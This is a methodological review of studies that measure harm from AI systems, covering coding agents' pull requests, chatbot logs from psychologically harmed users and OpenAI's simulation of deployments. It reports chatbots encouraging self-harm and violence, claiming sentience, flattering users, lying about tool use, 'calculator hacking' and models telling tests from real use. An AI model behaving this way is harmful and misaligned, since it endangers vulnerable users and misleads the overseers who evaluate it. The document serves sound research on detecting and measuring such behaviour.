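The mix of agents accounts for more than half of the gap between bug fixes and the average in the bottom row, so the gap is not good evidence that agents are bad at fixing bugs. Devin is the only agent whose bug fixes are merged clearly less often than its other requests. The counts in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) show that bug fixes make up 40% of Copilot's requests and 20% of Codex's, so Copilot, which has the lowest merge rate, contributes a large share of them. If developers had merged each agent's bug fixes at that agent's overall rate, the pooled merge rate for bug fixes would still be only 67%. The mix can't explain the results for documentation and performance, which differ from the average in the same direction for every agent with more than three such requests.

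It is hard to separate an agent's effect from its repository's, because most repositories use only one agent. In the preprint *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, Russo (2026) found a single agent in 285 of 392 repositories. When *VeeReview* (2026) relabelled every pull request with the most common agent in its repository, the label changed for only 139 of 3,648 requests. A few repositories also account for much of the data. One supplied 39.3% of the 19,403 AIDev pull requests from which *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) drew its sample.

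Repositories differ greatly in how readily they reject agents' pull requests. Russo estimates an intraclass correlation of 0.26 for rejection, after adjusting for the request, the agent and the repository's popularity, language and activity. In his model, the odds of rejection are about 2.9 times as high in a repository one standard deviation stricter than average as in an average one. The same repositories differ less in how often they reject pull requests from humans.

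A project's strictness can easily be confounded with the features in the first table. A project that runs forty automated checks gives an agent more chances to fail than a project with none, and may also have more demanding maintainers. Popularity can also be a proxy for strictness. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of 1,102 performance fixes, each additional log unit of stars multiplied the odds of acceptance by 0.58. That multiplier was 0.98 once the model included measures of how earlier requests to the repository had been handled.

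What a merge shows also depends on who decided to merge. Repository owners or members started at least 43.8% of the agent requests that Russo checked for this, and they may have merged their own agent's work. In the curated subset, 57.7% of the merged requests were merged within six minutes. A merge that fast may show only that the developer who started the agent was satisfied.

### A separate baseline for each repository

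A regression can account for strictness by giving each repository its own baseline. For request *i* in repository *r*, let *p*<sub>ri</sub> be the probability of rejection:

$$\log\frac{p_{ri}}{1-p_{ri}} = \alpha_r + \beta x_{ri} + \gamma z_{ri}$$

Here α<sub>r</sub> is the repository's baseline, *x*<sub>ri</sub> is the feature of interest and *z*<sub>ri</sub> stands for anything else the analyst adjusts for, such as the task type. As before, the odds ratio is e<sup>β</sup>. In an invented example, *x* is 1 for a large request and 0 for a small one, and there is no *z*:

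| Repository | Large requests | Rejected | Small requests | Rejected | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90 | 60 (67%) | 30 | 15 (50%) | 2.0 |
| Lenient | 22 | 4 (18%) | 90 | 9 (10%) | 2.0 |
| Both together | 112 | 64 (57%) | 120 | 24 (20%) | 5.3 |

In each repository, the odds of rejection are twice as high for large requests as for small ones. The pooled odds ratio is 5.3 because the strict repository receives most of the large requests. With a separate baseline for each repository, the regression fits the table exactly. The baseline is the logarithm of the odds of rejecting a small request. It is 0 for the strict repository, where those odds are 1, and −2.20 for the lenient one, where they are 1/9. In both, β is 0.69, the logarithm of 2. The regression by Ehsani and colleagues has no separate baselines for repositories, agents or task types, so its odds ratios correspond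 to the pooled ratio in the bottom row.

Analysts can estimate such a model with mixed effects or with conditional logistic regression. A mixed-effects model treats the baselines as draws from one normal distribution, α<sub>r</sub> ~ N(α, τ²), which helps when many repositories have only one request. But it assumes that strictness is unrelated to the feature, which is false in the example. With few requests per repository, some of the confounding remains, though adding each repository's average request size to the model can reduce it. Conditional logistic regression avoids this assumption by comparing requests only within a repository, but it drops repositories that merged all their requests or rejected them all.

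Comparing pull requests within repositories can reverse a result. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues examined which of agents' merged pull requests later needed a fix. Across all repositories, the requests that needed a fix had received fewer reviews and comments than the others (a Cliff's delta of −0.24). Within repositories, requests with ten times as many reviews and comments had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. The results plausibly differ because projects with careful reviewers need fewer fixes overall, while reviewers within a project comment most on the changes that look troublesome. The within-repository analysis also adjusted for the number of files, so differences between repositories may not explain the whole reversal.

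The number of commits (saved sets of edits) in a request showed no association with fixes in the pooled data, but when requests were compared within repositories, tenfold more commits went with 6.1 times the odds of a fix. Most requests contain only a few commits, so a more realistic comparison is between one commit and three. By the model's formula, a request with three has about 1.7 times the odds of a request with one. These estimates rest on few events, since only 203 of 4,505 merged requests needed a verified fix.

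A per-repository baseline removes only the effects of factors that all pull requests to a repository share. Within a repository, maintainers may still give the agent routine work and keep delicate changes for themselves, or one maintainer may be stricter than another.

### Runs that never become pull requests

Users choose which agent gets which task, and often whether anyone else sees the result. According to Rahman and colleagues, a developer using Codex reviews its work before opening a pull request. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes Copilot as taking an issue that a maintainer has assigned and opening the pull request itself. Copilot's bad runs are therefore more likely to be visible than Codex's.

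This difference alone could produce a gap as large as the one between their merge rates. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks and produce 43 changes worth merging. One agent opens a request for every task and has a merge rate of 43%. The other agent's users discard 48 of its 57 bad changes without opening a request, so developers merge 43 of 52 requests, or 83%. These are the merge rates of Copilot and Codex, although nobody knows how many Codex runs users discarded.

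Selection can also create an association between a feature and rejection. Suppose that maintainers reject every request with a defect and merge all the others. Large and small changes are equally likely to have a defect, but developers check large changes more carefully before publishing them. They discard 75% of the defective large changes and 25% of the defective small ones.

| Size of change | All runs | Defective | Published | Published and rejected |
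|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 500 | 200 (40%) | 350 | 50 (14%) |
| Small | 500 | 200 (40%) | 450 | 150 (33%) |

Size is unrelated to defects, yet large changes have a risk ratio of 0.43 for rejection among the published requests. The ratio is distorted because developers discarded different shares of the defective changes in the two size groups before publication. If the shares had been equal, the ratio would have stayed at 1. Repository baselines don't correct this, because the distortion can occur within a single repository. An analyst would need the logs of the unpublished runs, which the agent's provider may have but AIDev does not include.

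Restricting the data to popular repositories adds another selection effect. *Why do you fail me, Mr. Bot?*, a student course report by Ahmed, Waheed and Souati, gives a failure rate of 8.2% in all of AIDev and 22.8% in the curated subset of popular repositories. The full collection contains many small projects where pull requests may get little scrutiny.

### What happens after a merge

Rejection is a poor measure of harm because a duplicate request takes a maintainer a few minutes to handle, while a merged change can carry a defect that reaches the project's users. Several studies therefore follow merged code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for later fixes, and Rahman and colleagues recorded when anyone first modified each added line. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) looked for reverts, which undo a change. All three are preprints.

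| Study | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Verified fix within 30 days | 74 of 2,012 agent requests (3.7%) and 95 of 4,063 human ones (2.3%) |
| Kraishan | Revert within 90 days | Codex 6.1%, Devin 14.5%, humans 11.5% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Line changed or deleted by the end of 2025 | Agents' lines had 0.83 times the hazard of human lines |

The first study comes closest to counting defects. It counted a later pull request as a fix only if a human or a language model judged that it repaired the specific change. Within 218 repositories, the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio was 1.62 (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39), so agents' merged code needed fixing more often. The researchers checked the language model's positive judgements and found that 90% were correct. The count excludes fixes that took longer than 30 days or changed only other files.

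The revert rates are harder to interpret. Kraishan looked for revert messages in later commits to each request's most-changed file, but those commits may undo someone else's work. The comparison also pools requests across repositories. It includes 17,756 merged Codex requests, but the repositories that the human requests came from had only 9,750 agent requests in total, so at least 45% of the Codex requests come from projects with no human requests in the comparison.

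People may change a line to repair it or to add a feature, so the third outcome is a weaker measure of defects. Its results also depend heavily on the analysis. Agents' lines lasted longer than human lines when each pull request had equal weight, but there was no significant difference when each line had equal weight. A follow-up preprint, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), reports 88 versions of the analysis, 22 of which compared Devin's code with human code across repositories. When lines were treated as independent, 15 of the 22 found that people modified Devin's code sooner. Only 3 did when the standard errors allowed for clustering by repository, and none found a difference within repositories.

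Kraishan also searched the added code in 8,933 requests, merged or not, for patterns that suggest security defects, such as passwords written into the code. Such patterns appeared in 2.9% of agents' requests and 4.6% of human ones. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its median request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for humans, and a longer request is more likely to contain a match. The search could not show whether an attacker could exploit any of the matches.

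## Chatbot conversations and psychological harm

When a chatbot conversation harms a person, the harm happens outside the log, unlike a defect in merged code, which stays in the repository where somebody can find it later. Researchers must learn about the harm from the person, relatives or a questionnaire, and then look for what in the messages might have contributed.

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 19 chatbot users who had reported psychological harm, or whose families had reported it. Some answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people emotionally harmed by AI. Several users believed that their chatbot was conscious, or that it had helped them make a great discovery in physics. One user died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

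### Coding 391,562 messages

The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. A team that included a psychiatrist and a psychologist read samples and drew up 28 codes, some for users' messages and some for the chatbot's. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, using the three previous messages as context. The threshold for a match was 7 for most codes and 9 for self-harm, violence and a few others.

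To check the labels, the researchers took 20 messages per code, ten that the model had flagged and ten chosen at random. Three people judged each message, and the majority decided. The table shows five of the chatbot codes, with rates averaged over the participants.

| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Flags that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed or encouraged the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
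| Ascribed grand significance to the user or the conversation | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresented its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

The labels for sentience and romance look reliable, though very few messages were checked. The 37.5% figure for grand significance may be much too high. If only 4 in 13 flags are right, the true share is closer to 12%, although the human judges hardly agreed with one another about this code either.

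### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Two researchers read every user message the model had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. After the suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After the violent messages, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. Moore and colleagues also give 17% for encouragement in one passage, possibly confusing it with the figure for discouragement.

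These percentages are uncertain because the researchers did not recheck all the replies. In the validation sample, people confirmed only three of ten flags for encouraging violence and three of ten for encouraging self-harm. The messages also come from very few people. Only two participants sent five or more violent messages, and only three sent five or more suicidal ones.

A single exchange can still document a dangerous failure, even when developers don't know how often it happens. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and he wrote about killing its staff. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then take revenge if he still wanted to.

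### Which messages go with longer conversations

Moore and colleagues also looked for chatbot behaviours that might keep people talking. For each code, they fitted a regression with one row per message:

$$\log L_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_t + \beta_2 f_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here *L*<sub>t</sub> is the number of messages still to come, *x*<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the message has the code and 0 otherwise, and *f*<sub>t</sub> is the fraction of the conversation already completed. The ratio of the remaining length after a message with the code to that after a message without it is e<sup>β₁</sup>. This ratio was above 2 for romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot expressed it, and at least 1.5 for messages in which the chatbot implied sentience.

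This regression can't show that such messages prolong a conversation. Suppose that a chatbot implies sentience only after the fiftieth message, and that this has no effect on whether the user continues. Halfway through a 20-message conversation, there are no sentience claims and 10 messages remain. Halfway through a 200-message conversation, there are sentience claims and 100 messages remain. The regression estimate would be that the claims increase the number of remaining messages tenfold.

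The error comes from adjusting for the fraction of the conversation completed. At any given fraction, the remaining length is a fixed share of the total length, so the coefficient mostly measures whether a code is more common in conversations that turned out to be long. The predictors of coding failures that used the first 25% of a finished run had the same flaw. A better analysis would take one person's conversations that reached message 50 and test whether those with a sentience claim at that point went on for longer. Moore and colleagues write in their abstract that romance and sentience claims could either promote heavy use or result from it. Their data don't establish their conclusion that relational themes "promoted" very long conversations.

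Moore and colleagues report that the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest within three messages after a user did so. By their formula, the baseline chance over three messages is at least 31%, so the probability can't have risen more than about threefold, and 7.4 must be an odds ratio. The baseline also pools all 19 people, some of whom had romantic conversations while others discussed physics. This difference between people would produce a high ratio even if no message influenced the next.

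### The fusion-fission reanalysis

The physicists Johnson and Huo (2026) reanalysed the same logs in a preprint, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*. Their mathematical theory proposes that the conversation so far pulls a model towards desirable or undesirable replies. They derived three predictions for long conversations and published them eleven months before the Stanford logs were available. The predictions were that the share of earlier messages that were undesirable would matter more than the length of the conversation, that an undesirable message from the user would act as a trigger, and that undesirable replies would persist.

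The researchers tested these predictions on 207,443 chatbot turns from 3,278 conversations, with the Stanford labels. The outcome was whether the chatbot's next turn was undesirable. They fitted a logistic regression using generalised estimating equations, with each participant's turns treated as a cluster.

| Predictor | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier content that was undesirable | 4.73 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
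| User's previous message was undesirable | 2.70 | 1.75 to 4.18 |
| Length of the conversation so far | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.17 |

Johnson and Huo argue that only their theory predicts this order. But the size of an odds ratio depends on the units of the predictor. If the share of earlier undesirable content runs from 0 to 1, an odds ratio of 4.73 compares a wholly undesirable history with a wholly desirable one, and an increase of ten percentage points multiplies the odds by only 1.17. The result for length is also hard to interpret. If longer conversations are more likely to turn undesirable and then stay that way, the share of earlier undesirable content is a mediator, and adjusting for it would hide the effect of length.

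Differences between conversations could produce the largest odds ratio even if earlier messages had no effect on later ones. Suppose 60% of the chatbot's turns are undesirable in conversations about its awakening and 10% are in all others, and no turn affects any other. After a long history, one can tell which kind of conversation it is from the share of earlier turns that were undesirable. The odds that the next turn is undesirable are then 1.5 in the first kind and 0.11 in the second, a ratio of 13.5.

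The shuffled comparison deals with this problem. Johnson and Huo randomly reordered the labels within each conversation 100 times, keeping the user's and chatbot's turns in their places. Each conversation kept its own number of undesirable turns, so differences between conversations could not create a pattern. The correlation between one chatbot turn and the next was 0.09 in the real order and averaged −0.07 in the shuffled orders. None of the 100 shuffles produced a correlation as high as the real one, which gives a p-value of 1/101, or 0.0099.

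Undesirable turns therefore come in runs, though the correlation is weak. A change of topic could also produce such runs, for example if a user talked about work for an hour and then about whether the chatbot has a soul. Shuffling breaks up these blocks of topic as well as any influence of one message on the next, so it cannot separate the two explanations. Johnson and Huo acknowledge that the regression tests only whether undesirable content carries forward, not the geometry inside the model that their theory describes.

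### What 19 clusters can support

These intervals are less reliable than the hundreds of thousands of messages would suggest, because the messages come from only 19 people. Two of them wrote or received 48% of the messages. If each person's messages are much alike, a rate pooled over all messages is about as informative as one based on six or seven people with equal weight.

Both analyses correctly cluster their standard errors by participant. However, the usual correction estimates the variation between clusters from the clusters themselves, so it tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are fewer than a few dozen clusters. Very unequal clusters make this worse. Johnson and Huo report a p-value of 3 × 10<sup>−23</sup> for the share of earlier content, but it depends on an approximation that is unreliable that far into the tail with 19 clusters.

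A cruder test avoids the approximation by estimating the association separately for each person and counting how many estimates have the same sign. With 19 people, at least 15 estimates must have the same sign for a two-sided p-value below 0.05. Five participants supplied only one conversation each, so a test that compares each person's own conversations can use only 14 people, and at least 12 of their estimates must have the same sign. Large, consistent associations could pass this test, but it would miss a behaviour that matters for only a third of users.

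### Why harmed people alone are not enough

Even with 1,900 such participants, the study could not show which behaviours predict harm, because everyone in the sample was harmed. The chatbot affirmed or encouraged the user in 65% of its messages, but it may do so as often with people who come to no harm. Moore and colleagues also left out logs without signs of delusion, so the high rates of delusional content partly reflect how they chose the logs. They state that their codes describe these participants and cannot identify delusional conversations in general.

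A case-control study would also include people who were not harmed. In the invented example below, 600 of a chatbot's one million users come to harm. Researchers find 200 of the harmed users (the cases) and choose 200 unharmed users at random (the controls). They then check each person's log to see whether the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

| Chatbot's sentience claims | Cases | Controls |
|---|---|---|
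| In the log | 100 | 40 |
| Not in the log | 100 | 160 |

The odds ratio is (100 × 160)/(100 × 40) = 4. With 400 controls, the right-hand column would be about 80 and 320, and the odds ratio would still be 4. But the apparent rate of harm among users with sentience claims in their logs would fall from 71% (100 of 140) to 56% (100 of 180). Neither percentage measures a user's risk of harm, because both depend on how many cases and controls the researchers choose to include.

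Because harm is rare, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio. To convert this ratio into a risk, the researchers need the base rate of harm from another source. For example, if the ratio is 4, the base rate is 600 per million users, and 20% of users see sentience claims, the risk is about 1,500 per million for those users and 375 per million for the rest.

The case-control design suits rare harms because it needs few people. If 10 of 19 cases and 4 of 19 controls saw the claims, the odds ratio is 4.2, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 17. Using ten controls per case, with the same proportion of controls having seen the claims (40 of 190), would narrow the interval to between 1.6 and 11. Each person counts once, however many messages they sent.

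Choosing the controls is harder than the arithmetic. They should be people who would have become cases in the study if they had been harmed, which means users of the same chatbot in the same months. This is difficult when the cases are volunteers from a support group. If people join the group because a chatbot told them it was conscious, sentience claims will be more common among the cases than among harmed users generally. Researchers should count only messages sent before the harm began, or before a matching date for the controls. The labeller should not know who was harmed.

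In the preprint *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied Microsoft's detectors for behaviours such as claiming emotions to 6,237 chatbot replies from the Stanford study population. The detectors flagged 14.9% of them, compared with 1.5% of about 10,000 replies in WildChat, a general collection of conversations. But WildChat's users talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and probably for other purposes, so the comparison can't separate the effects of model, user and topic from any role the behaviours play in harm.

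### Distress before the conversation

The most troublesome confounder is the user's state of mind. A person in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours, steer it towards love or consciousness, and come to harm that would have happened anyway. In the example, suppose that the researchers know who was already distressed before the conversations began:

| Users | Cases with / without claims | Controls with / without claims | Odds ratio |
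|---|---|---|---|
| Already distressed | 96 / 64 | 24 / 16 | 1.0 |
| Not distressed | 4 / 36 | 16 / 144 | 1.0 |
| All | 100 / 100 | 40 / 160 | 4.0 |

Within each group, the cases saw sentience claims no more often than the controls. The overall odds ratio is 4 because 80% of the cases were already distressed, compared with 20% of the controls, and distressed users saw more of these claims.

Researchers can't reliably use chat logs to adjust for users' earlier mental health. In the Stanford study, 15 of the 19 participants had at least five messages that the model labelled as mentioning their own mental disorder, and 16 had at least five that expressed isolation. But a message written in the third month may describe an old problem or one that the chatbot helped to cause, and adjusting for the second kind would remove part of the effect under study. Researchers would need medical records or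 a questionnaire from before the heavy use began.

Matching cases and controls on the length of their conversations would create the same difficulty, because long conversations may be a sign of earlier distress but may also be how a flattering chatbot does harm.

### Two studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied the question by observing users and by running a randomised trial. They measured questionnaire answers and emotional signs in the conversations, which are milder outcomes than the harms in the Stanford logs.

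Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automatic classifiers on more than three million conversations without any human reading them. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with heavy users, who had ranked among the top 1,000 by voice messages on at least one day. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content. The 4,076 survey replies from the two groups were broadly similar, though heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. The survey was voluntary and appeared only on the website, so it may have missed the people most attached to the voice on their phones.

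Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in a companion paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or free conversation. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

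The two studies' findings on voice seem to conflict. In a preliminary analysis of 398,707 conversations, Phang and colleagues found that most emotional signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, however, people with the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower on emotional dependence than people with text, on a scale from 1 to 5, after adjustment for time spent. One likely reason for the difference is that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice, which would make emotional signs more common there even if voice didn't make people attached. The trial removed that choice by assigning people to voice or text at random.

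Adjusting for time partly undoes the benefit of randomising. People spent 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice, so the assignment affected how long they used the chatbot. Comparing people who spent equal time leaves out any harm the engaging voice does by keeping them longer. In the same regression, more daily use was associated with greater dependence (coefficient 0.10). If that is the effect of one extra minute, the additional 1.8 minutes would add 0.18 points, more than the 0.11-point reduction that voice appeared to produce. The most useful figure for a developer would be the difference between the assigned groups, with no adjustment for time.

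Both studies found a link between more time using a chatbot and worse outcomes, but neither randomised how much time people spent. In the trial, people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and saw less of other people, after adjustment for how lonely and sociable they were at the start. This adjustment removes some of the confounding from differences between users, but a person whose life got worse in the second week could still have turned to the chatbot because of it. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that the small fall in average loneliness over the four weeks could come from holidays or the season.

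A trial of this size can detect small average changes in ordinary users, but it can't measure rare, severe harm. A hypothetical rate of 600 in a million would produce, on average, less than one case among 981 people. The observational study covered enough users to include such cases, but its classifiers did not record who was harmed.

### Rates without a denominator

News reports and support groups supply cases of severe harm, but not the number of people exposed. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, a 2026 workshop paper by Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, points out that a count of incidents depends on how often people report harm, how much they use the systems and how often use leads to harm. The paper tries to separate these three factors for conversations in which American users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It counts a conversation as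 harmful if the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, whatever happens to the user afterwards.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations seeking such support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

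Reports rose sixfold while the estimated share of harmful conversations fell by almost half. The number of harmful conversations still grew, because use grew faster than the replies improved.

Mengesha and colleagues built these estimates from a few published figures. OpenAI reported that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the paper applies this rate to all chatbots. The harmful share comes from OpenAI's tests, which imply that about 60% of replies were undesired until July 2025 and 8% by the end of that year. The whole improvement in the bottom row therefore comes from one company's tests of its own models. Those tests used difficult conversations, so the estimates for ordinary ones are probably too high. The mix of users may also have changed as new model versions arrived. Allowing for rough errors in the inputs, the paper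 estimates the probability that use rose while the harmful share fell at only 58.6%.

A company can do better by sampling its own users' conversations. Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude for disempowerment potential, meaning signs that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe forms appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. This rate has a proper denominator, but it measures how often conversations showed this potential, not how many people were harmed. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential. Training a chatbot to earn good ratings could therefore make the problem worse, and monitoring based on complaints would miss many of these conversations.

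### Detecting risk factors instead of harm

Akpinar and colleagues argue that a company cannot detect psychological harm from single messages and should instead track how the chatbot behaves. They chose eight behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm. In four of them, the chatbot presents itself as conscious, as having emotions, as having a body or as having lived a human life. In the others, it encourages attachment, offers itself as a replacement for people, promises unconditional agreement or helps to violate someone's privacy.

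The preprint's best detector works in two stages. A classifier that needs little compute screens every reply, and a language model judges only the suspicious ones. On held-out replies labelled by a person, the detector reached an average precision of 86% and found 76% of the behaviours. On WildChat, screening avoided 97% of the calls to the language model. The preprint gives WildChat flag rates of 1.5% for the two-stage detector and 0.4% for the language model alone. These figures may have been swapped, because both stages must flag a reply and the combination should therefore not flag more than the language model alone. If so, the rate in the Stanford population would be about 37 times the WildChat rate instead of ten times.

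Flags also cluster within conversations. In the Stanford population, a reply that followed one with a given behaviour showed the same behaviour 3.6 to 7.3 times as often as the average reply, depending on the behaviour. That average covers all conversations, so some of the clustering arises because a behaviour is more common in some conversations than in others. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that repeated flags could help monitor a conversation over time. Role-play also makes flags harder to interpret. In conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, the language model flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming a body, mostly where the chatbot was narrating actions in a scene.

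In medicine, a risk factor is something that researchers have found to be associated with a disease. The eight behaviours don't yet meet that standard, and Akpinar and colleagues say that linking them to users' outcomes is the most important remaining work. Their detectors could measure exposure in a case-control study by labelling the conversations of harmed and unharmed users in the same way. Researchers would still have to find the harmed users and establish what their mental health was like before they started talking to the chatbot.

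## Replaying production conversations to a new model

Suppose a company replaces the model behind its chatbot, and its detectors then flag a behaviour, such as encouraging emotional dependence, more often. The new model may be worse, or users may be having more of the conversations in which any model would behave this way. To separate these explanations, researchers at OpenAI have the new model write the next reply in conversations that users had with the old one. A language model then judges whether the replies show misbehaviour. The method does not measure harm to users.

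### Standardising to a fixed mix

Epidemiologists have long used standardisation to compare death rates in populations of different ages. For a chatbot, the analyst calculates the rate of a behaviour within each group of similar conversations, then averages the groups using the same mix for both models. In this invented example, the behaviour is claiming to have finished work that the chatbot has not done:

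| Conversations | Old model: share of traffic | Old model: rate per 1,000 | New model: share of traffic | New model: rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 20% | 10 | 60% | 8 |
| Everything else | 80% | 2 | 40% | 1 |
| All | 100% | 3.6 | 100% | 5.2 |

The overall rate rises from 3.6 to 5.2, although the new model does better in both groups. If *w*<sub>g</sub> is the share of group *g* in the chosen mix and *r*<sub>g</sub> is the model's rate in that group, the standardised rate is

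$$r_{std} = \sum_g w_g\, r_g$$

With the old mix, the new model's rate is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.4. The change of model therefore lowered the rate by 1.2, and the change in traffic raised it by 2.8. With the new mix, the old model's rate would have been 6.8. The new model lowers the rate by a third on the old mix and by about a quarter on the new one. If the new model were better at coding and worse at everything else, which model looked better could depend on the mix.

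Even after stratification, conversations in the same group can differ between models, for example if users bring harder coding problems to the new model. Replaying conversations avoids this because both models answer the same messages.

*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026), from the image-sharing company Pinterest, does roughly the reverse of standardisation. It groups content by a risk score, estimates how much of each group breaks the rules, and applies those rates to the mix of scores in each experiment. This avoids the need to label every experiment separately, but it would miss any change that an experiment caused in the rate within a group.

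### The next reply in a past conversation

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI preprint, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe a method they call Deployment Simulation. They pick users' messages at random from recent conversations, delete everything after each one, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a language model checks each reply for known kinds. They use the share of replies that show a given behaviour as the predicted rate of that behaviour after release.

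The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions. The 20 categories of misbehaviour include disallowed content, such as harassment, and deception, such as inventing the result of a web search. After each release, they ran the same checks on the new model's real conversations. Because the same grader produced the predicted and the actual rates, the two can agree even if its labels are wrong.

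The team registered its predictions for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered its final predictions on 20 April, after the release but a day before any team member looked at the outcomes. The analyses of the earlier models were retrospective.

Tests built from real conversations are also harder to recognise, which matters because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly all the traditional evaluations as tests.

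### Which rates rose and which fell

The comparison method was Challenging Prompts, a set of tests that OpenAI already used in launch decisions. It consists of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Nine categories of disallowed content and three changes of model gave 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

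That gap comes from only five of the 13 comparisons, in which the two methods disagreed and the simulation was right each time (p = 0.06 in a sign test). Three of the five concern extremism, where neither model gave an unsafe reply in the tests, so the tests predicted no change. Only four of the 13 come from the blind GPT-5.4 predictions. When the actual change was smaller than 1.5-fold, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 comparisons and the tests in 9.

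### How far off the predicted rates were

OpenAI gives a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical prediction for a rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors are about ten times larger. These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
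| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools but missed similar rises in the last two rows. Overall, it did not beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues scored each prediction by how improbable it made the observed count, so a few common behaviours largely determined the overall score. With the fabricated-facts category left out, the simulation would have scored better than the old rates. It did better than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold and in 3 of the other 9, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will change.

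Across the three most recent models, the predicted and actual rates have a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, mostly because some behaviours are far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published actual rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the predictions and about 0.87 with GPT-5.2's old rates.

GPT-5.1 had begun to use its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, which is known as calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues later audited a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found that the audit would have revealed this behaviour before the real release. It was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in these models' ChatGPT conversations. However, the method's worst error was also on calculator hacking, because its predicted rate for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21.

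To find the source of such errors, they had GPT-5.4 reply in its own past conversations as well as in GPT-5.2's. If *r*(A→B) is the rate when model A replies in model B's conversations, the total error is a product of two parts:

$$\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4\to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4\to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first part of the error comes from the change in traffic, and the second from differences between the simulation and the real service. The second part accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Without the second part, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was their software for generating replies, which differed from the live version and which they have since changed.

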